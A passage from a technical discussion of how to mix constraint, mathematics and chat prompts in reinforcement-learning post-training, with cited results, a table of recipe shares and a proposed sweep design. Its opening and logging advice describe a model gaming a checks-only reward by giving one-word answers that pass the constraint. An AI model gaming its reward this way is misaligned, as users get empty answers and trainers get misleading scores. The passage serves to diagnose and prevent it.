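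Lowering the constraint share might slow this collapse, but there is no strong reason to expect it to prevent the collapse. A model can tell a mathematics problem from a request for a chapter, so it could learn to solve the problem in full and still answer the chapter request with one word. The reward for constraint prompts has to depend on how well the response does the task, as well as on whether it meets the constraint.

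*LIFT* also compares four mixtures of its own data on a larger model, Qwen3-32B: tasks with outlines, tasks without outlines, both kinds together, and both with extra constraint types in the style of IFBench. The combined set was controlled for size. Training only on outlined tasks raised the score on tasks without outlines from 0.604 to 0.805, while the combined set raised it to 0.896. Training only on tasks without outlines raised the score on outlined tasks from 0.691 to 0.798, while the combined set raised it to 0.919. Presenting the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

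So a set with both kinds of task did better than either kind alone at transferring to the other. But all four mixtures contain only constraint data, and the experiments did not test mathematics or open-ended chat. The results help with choosing constraint prompts and don't show how many general prompts to add.

### Shares in other recipes

Other published mixtures for reinforcement learning vary widely. The full mixture in *NebulaExp-8B* combines 27,500 mathematics prompts, 11,000 code prompts and 14,500 constraint prompts from Tülu 3's set. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses about 13,000 prompts, of which 5,000 have explicit constraints, 5,000 are writing requests and 3,000 are requests for help with decisions. Ren and colleagues used mostly constraint prompts, with some mathematics and science.

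| Recipe | Constraint prompts | All prompts | Constraint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NebulaExp-8B* | 14,500 | 53,000 | 27% |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* | 5,000 | 13,000 | 38% |
| Tülu 3 | 14,973 | 29,946 | 50% |
| Ren and colleagues | 13,570 | 20,000 | 68% |
| Ye and colleagues | 7,906 | 7,906 | 100% |

*Beyond the Trade-off* also mixes constraint prompts with mathematics and science, and puts one to five constraints in each instruction. None of these recipes varied the balance between constraint, mathematics and chat prompts while holding the rest of the training fixed. The shares therefore show what developers have used, but they give no experimental basis for preferring 27 percent to 50.

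The evidence is better for combining several kinds of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compares a single overall quality score, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and a combination of the two with code checks. The combination gave the highest and steadiest IFEval results over most of the training. Adding the code checks improved results beyond what the score and criteria achieved together.

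### Testing the share in reinforcement learning

A fixed-total sweep at this stage could start from a preference-tuned model and use 30,000 prompts, with constraint shares of 12.5, 25, 50 and 75 percent. The remaining prompts would be half mathematics and half chat, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. Each share needs two runs, one that rewards responses to constraint prompts only for passing the checks and one that also rewards their quality. If chat quality falls as the constraint share rises in the first set of runs but not in the second, the checks-only reward is causing the drop and the developer can keep a high share.

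The developer should log four things for each type of prompt as training proceeds:

1. **The fraction of groups with mixed rewards.** If nearly all constraint prompts pass, raising their share will add little, and harder prompts would be a better use of the budget.
2. **Median response length, and the number of short responses with high rewards.** *LIFT*'s limits of 30 words and a score of 0.8 are a usable starting point, but prompts that ask for short answers need to be left out of the count.
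3. **Drift from the starting model.** Constraint prompts may move the model further per step than mathematics does. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence, as well as after equal numbers of steps, helps to separate the share from the amount of change.
4. **Scores on new constraints and on chat.** Someone should read a sample of the responses too, because AlpacaEval's length correction can fail on uniformly short answers.

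These runs take far more compute than SFT. Tülu 3's final run took 65 hours on eight processors for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 10 hours for preference tuning. A developer without enough compute for eight runs could test only the 25 and 50 percent shares, with the quality reward in both, and save checkpoints often enough to stop before the chat score falls.
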